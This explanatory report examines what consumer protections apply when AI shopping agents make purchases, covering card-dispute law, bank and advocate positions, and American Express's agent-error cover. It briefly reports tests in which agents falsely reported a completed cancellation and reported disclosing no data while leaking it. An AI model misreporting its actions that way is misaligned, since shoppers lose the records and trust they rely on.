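Under US credit-card law, a charge isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his account. The court held that he couldn't claim unauthorised use because he had benefited from the arrangement. A shopper who signs a mandate allowing an agent to spend up to $200 at Demo Merchant has given much clearer permission than that cardholder did.

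The same mandate can help the shopper prove that the goods were wrong. The merchant's signed order names a "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", so the merchant can't easily argue that it promised something else. But if the shopper reports the charge as fraud, the merchant can respond with the mandate, and the shopper may lose a dispute that would have succeeded if filed as "counterfeit".

The signed order may not contain every promise that mattered. If a product page described a bag as leather but the order gave only its name and price, the shopper needs a copy of the original page, because the seller may have changed it since. A wallet could save the page automatically at the time of purchase.

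### Rights in the US, UK and EU

These are the main rights when a person buys from a business by card.

| Place and card | Charge the shopper didn't authorise | Authorised charge, but missing, fake or misdescribed goods |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Shopper loses at most $50 | Written dispute within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge |
| US debit card | At most $50 if reported within two days of discovery, or $500 within 60 days; no cap on later losses | No general federal right against the bank, but network rules may allow a chargeback |
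| UK | Usually at most £35, if reported within 13 months | Claim against the seller; for items costing over £100 and up to £30,000, a credit-card issuer is equally liable |
| EU | Usually at most €50, if reported within 13 months | Claim against the seller for defects that appear within at least two years of delivery |

The American 60-day dispute right covers goods that never arrive or that differ from what the seller agreed to deliver, but not complaints about the quality of goods the shopper has accepted. For those, a separate rule lets a cardholder withhold payment from the issuer, but only on purchases over $50 made in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of home, and only up to the amount still unpaid. State law decides where an online purchase took place.

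None of these rights was written for shopping agents. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* notes that consumer finance law has long assumed that a person starts each transaction. In the US, the limits on debit-card liability may not apply if the customer gave the card or login to someone who then exceeded their authority. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear whether this exception covers giving an agent access, or what happens if an attacker takes over the agent. But the bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, which helps the customer when the records are poor.

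British and EU limits don't protect customers who were grossly negligent, and it is unclear when a vague instruction to an agent would count as gross negligence. The British credit-card claim also depends on a direct chain between the lender, the borrower and the seller. Which? has warned the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, that AI intermediaries could disrupt this chain. An agent that only fills in the shopper's card details probably leaves the chain intact, but a company that takes the shopper's money and then pays the seller itself may break it.

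To claim misrepresentation over a false product description, a buyer normally has to show that the description influenced the purchase. Courts have yet to settle whether influencing the buyer's software is enough. The buyer can often avoid this question by claiming breach of contract instead, because the seller has to supply goods that match their description, whether the buyer or the software read it.

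### What banks and consumer advocates want

The Consumer Bankers Association argues that immediate changes to the law are unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests private network rules that would bind AI developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks. Its members have an interest in the outcome because they handle disputes and pay for some refunds.

The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told Congress in August, on behalf of low-income clients, that consumer protection law "plainly applies" whether or not a company uses AI. It opposes safe harbours, which shield companies from liability, because they would shift the cost of misconduct to the people it hurts. It also asked Congress to monitor how the law is applied to agents. The two groups disagree less about whether the old laws apply than about who should pay while it remains unclear how they apply to agents.

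A customer whose complaint succeeds may still have to wait for usable money. The center reports complaints that banks credited a disputed amount and then froze it within hours. For someone with little in the bank, losing $200 even temporarily can lead to a missed bill.

Some banks may already be putting the risk on customers. *AI Agent Liability*, a blog post by Inteligencia (2026), reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in early December regulators were looking at whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair. A bank's terms can't remove rights that the law guarantees, but they can discourage customers from using them.

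On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that agentic shopping was developing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), their report said that customers were "not sure whether they will be protected" or whom to contact if something went wrong. It also warned that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a purchase and to explain more about how agents make decisions.

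Banks want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). At present, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees a global system of identifiers for companies, argues that existing law can allocate liability and that the main problem is a lack of reliable evidence.

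Such a record would settle many arguments about an agent that bought the wrong size. It would help less when a shopper received fake sneakers, because it wouldn't show where the shoes came from.

### American Express's promise to cover agents' mistakes

A card issuer can also promise refunds that the law doesn't require. In April 2026 American Express announced purchase protection for mistakes by registered AI agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes it as a future benefit and sets these conditions:

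- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its software kit for agentic purchases.
- The agent must send American Express a purchase intent that the cardholder has authenticated.
- The error must be eligible, for example a purchase that deviates from that intent.
- The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.

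A successful claim covers the full price and other reasonable charges caused directly by the error. American Express reviews each claim and may reject it if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". It can change the terms at any time. Customers keep their ordinary dispute rights.

Suppose a shopper authorises one pair of SuperShoes in women's size 9 for up to $200. If the agent buys size 8, the purchase deviates from the recorded intent and the promise should apply. But if the agent pays $199 for the right pair when another permitted shop sells it for $139, the purchase still matches the recorded intent. Adding "at a good price" to the request might not help, because American Express could call that subjective. The promise therefore works best for mistakes that code could have caught by comparing the order with the request.

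A counterfeit is also a poor fit, because the agent ordered the right product and the merchant sent the wrong one. American Express could blame the merchant and handle the claim as an ordinary dispute.

### Claims for counterfeit and misdescribed goods

Non-delivery is the easiest of these claims because the merchant has to produce evidence that the parcel arrived. The networks generally allow 120 days from the expected delivery date to file a claim. For misdescribed goods, the shopper usually has 120 days from delivery, needs the original description and photographs of what arrived, and must have tried to return the goods.

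Disputes over counterfeits require stronger proof. Visa's rules call for confirmation from someone such as the brand, a customs agency or an independent expert. An expert opinion can cost more than a cheap item, and some brands won't examine goods bought from other sellers. However, the 120-day dispute period can start when the shopper learns that the goods are fake, even if that is months later.

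Shoppers don't start a dispute if they never discover that a product is fake, and many who do discover it don't bother. Most South Koreans who bought fakes didn't claim a refund, according to a survey that Inside Retail Asia reported.

Suppose 100 shoppers each pay $199 for a fake, 40 notice, 30 of those complain in time and 24 win. They recover $4,776 of the $19,900 they paid, or 24%. If each fake costs the seller $20 and each lost dispute carries a $20 fee, the seller's average profit per pair is

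199 − 20 − 0.24 × (199 + 20) ≈ $126

At these prices, selling fakes remains profitable until about 82% of buyers win a refund. Card networks penalise merchants with many disputes, and an independent shop that lost 24 of every 100 sales would probably lose its ability to take cards. But on a marketplace, the network may see only the marketplace as the merchant. The counterfeiter's disputes then go unnoticed among millions of honest sales unless the marketplace tracks disputes by seller.

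### Claims for subscriptions and extras

A shopper who asked for shoes and was also charged for an unrequested warranty can dispute that charge using the original request and the itemised order. Those records are strong evidence if the mandate allowed the agent to buy only the shoes. If the mandate was broad and the agent accepted a pre-ticked box for the warranty, the shopper may have to rely on consumer laws against such boxes.

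A shopper who delays disputing renewals can recover less of the money. In the earlier example, a hidden $9.99 monthly plan produced $229.77 in renewals over two years. A 120-day chargeback window would cover about four of them, or $40. The 13-month British and EU limit would cover about 13, or $130, but only if the bank accepts that the renewals were unauthorised. The shopper might still sue the seller for the rest, but that would cost far more than the amount in dispute.

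A cancellation record is often the best proof that later charges were wrong. If an agent reports a cancellation it didn't complete, as happened in Liu's tests, the shopper has no such record to show the bank.

### Why overpaying is hard to reverse

The shopper who paid $199 for genuine shoes received the product described in the order at the stated price. No ordinary chargeback category covers missing a better price elsewhere. A false "was $299" claim might support a case against the seller, but the shopper would have to prove that the shop never charged $299 and perhaps that the claim affected the agent's choice.

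The best remedy is to return the shoes. Shoppers in the EU and UK have the right to withdraw from a purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If return postage costs $10 and the $139 pair is still available, the shopper saves $50. This right doesn't cover private sales or hotel bookings for fixed dates. American shoppers mostly depend on the shop's returns policy.

All of this depends on the shopper finding the lower price within two weeks. Someone who used an agent to avoid comparing prices has little reason to compare them after the parcel arrives.

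### Leaked data and bad advice

A chargeback reverses a payment, so it can't help a shopper whose agent gave a date of birth to a mattress shop and bought nothing. Under EU and British data protection law, the shopper can ask the shop to delete the data and claim compensation for damage caused by unlawful use. The shopper has to show actual damage, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a breach of the law isn't enough by itself. The US has no general federal equivalent, though some states give residents a right to deletion.

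Proving the source is even harder, because several companies may have held the date of birth by the time a criminal uses it, perhaps two years later. The shopper may not know about the leak, since agents in the AgentTell experiment often reported disclosing nothing. The National Consumer Law Center wants businesses to collect only the data reasonably necessary for what the customer requested, which would prevent some leaks.

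The remedy for a misinformed choice depends on what the shopper did next. Someone who paid a fake store $150 for boots that never arrived can dispute the charge as non-delivery, even though the agent's advice caused the purchase. The shopper who rejected the better kettle because of false reviews has no such claim, because nothing was wrong with the kettle they bought and its seller may have had nothing to do with the reviews.

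Shoppers could try to claim against the company that provides the agent, but the claim may be small, as with the kettle, where it would be for $20. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, because legal costs are high and providers' terms often require arbitration and restrict class actions.
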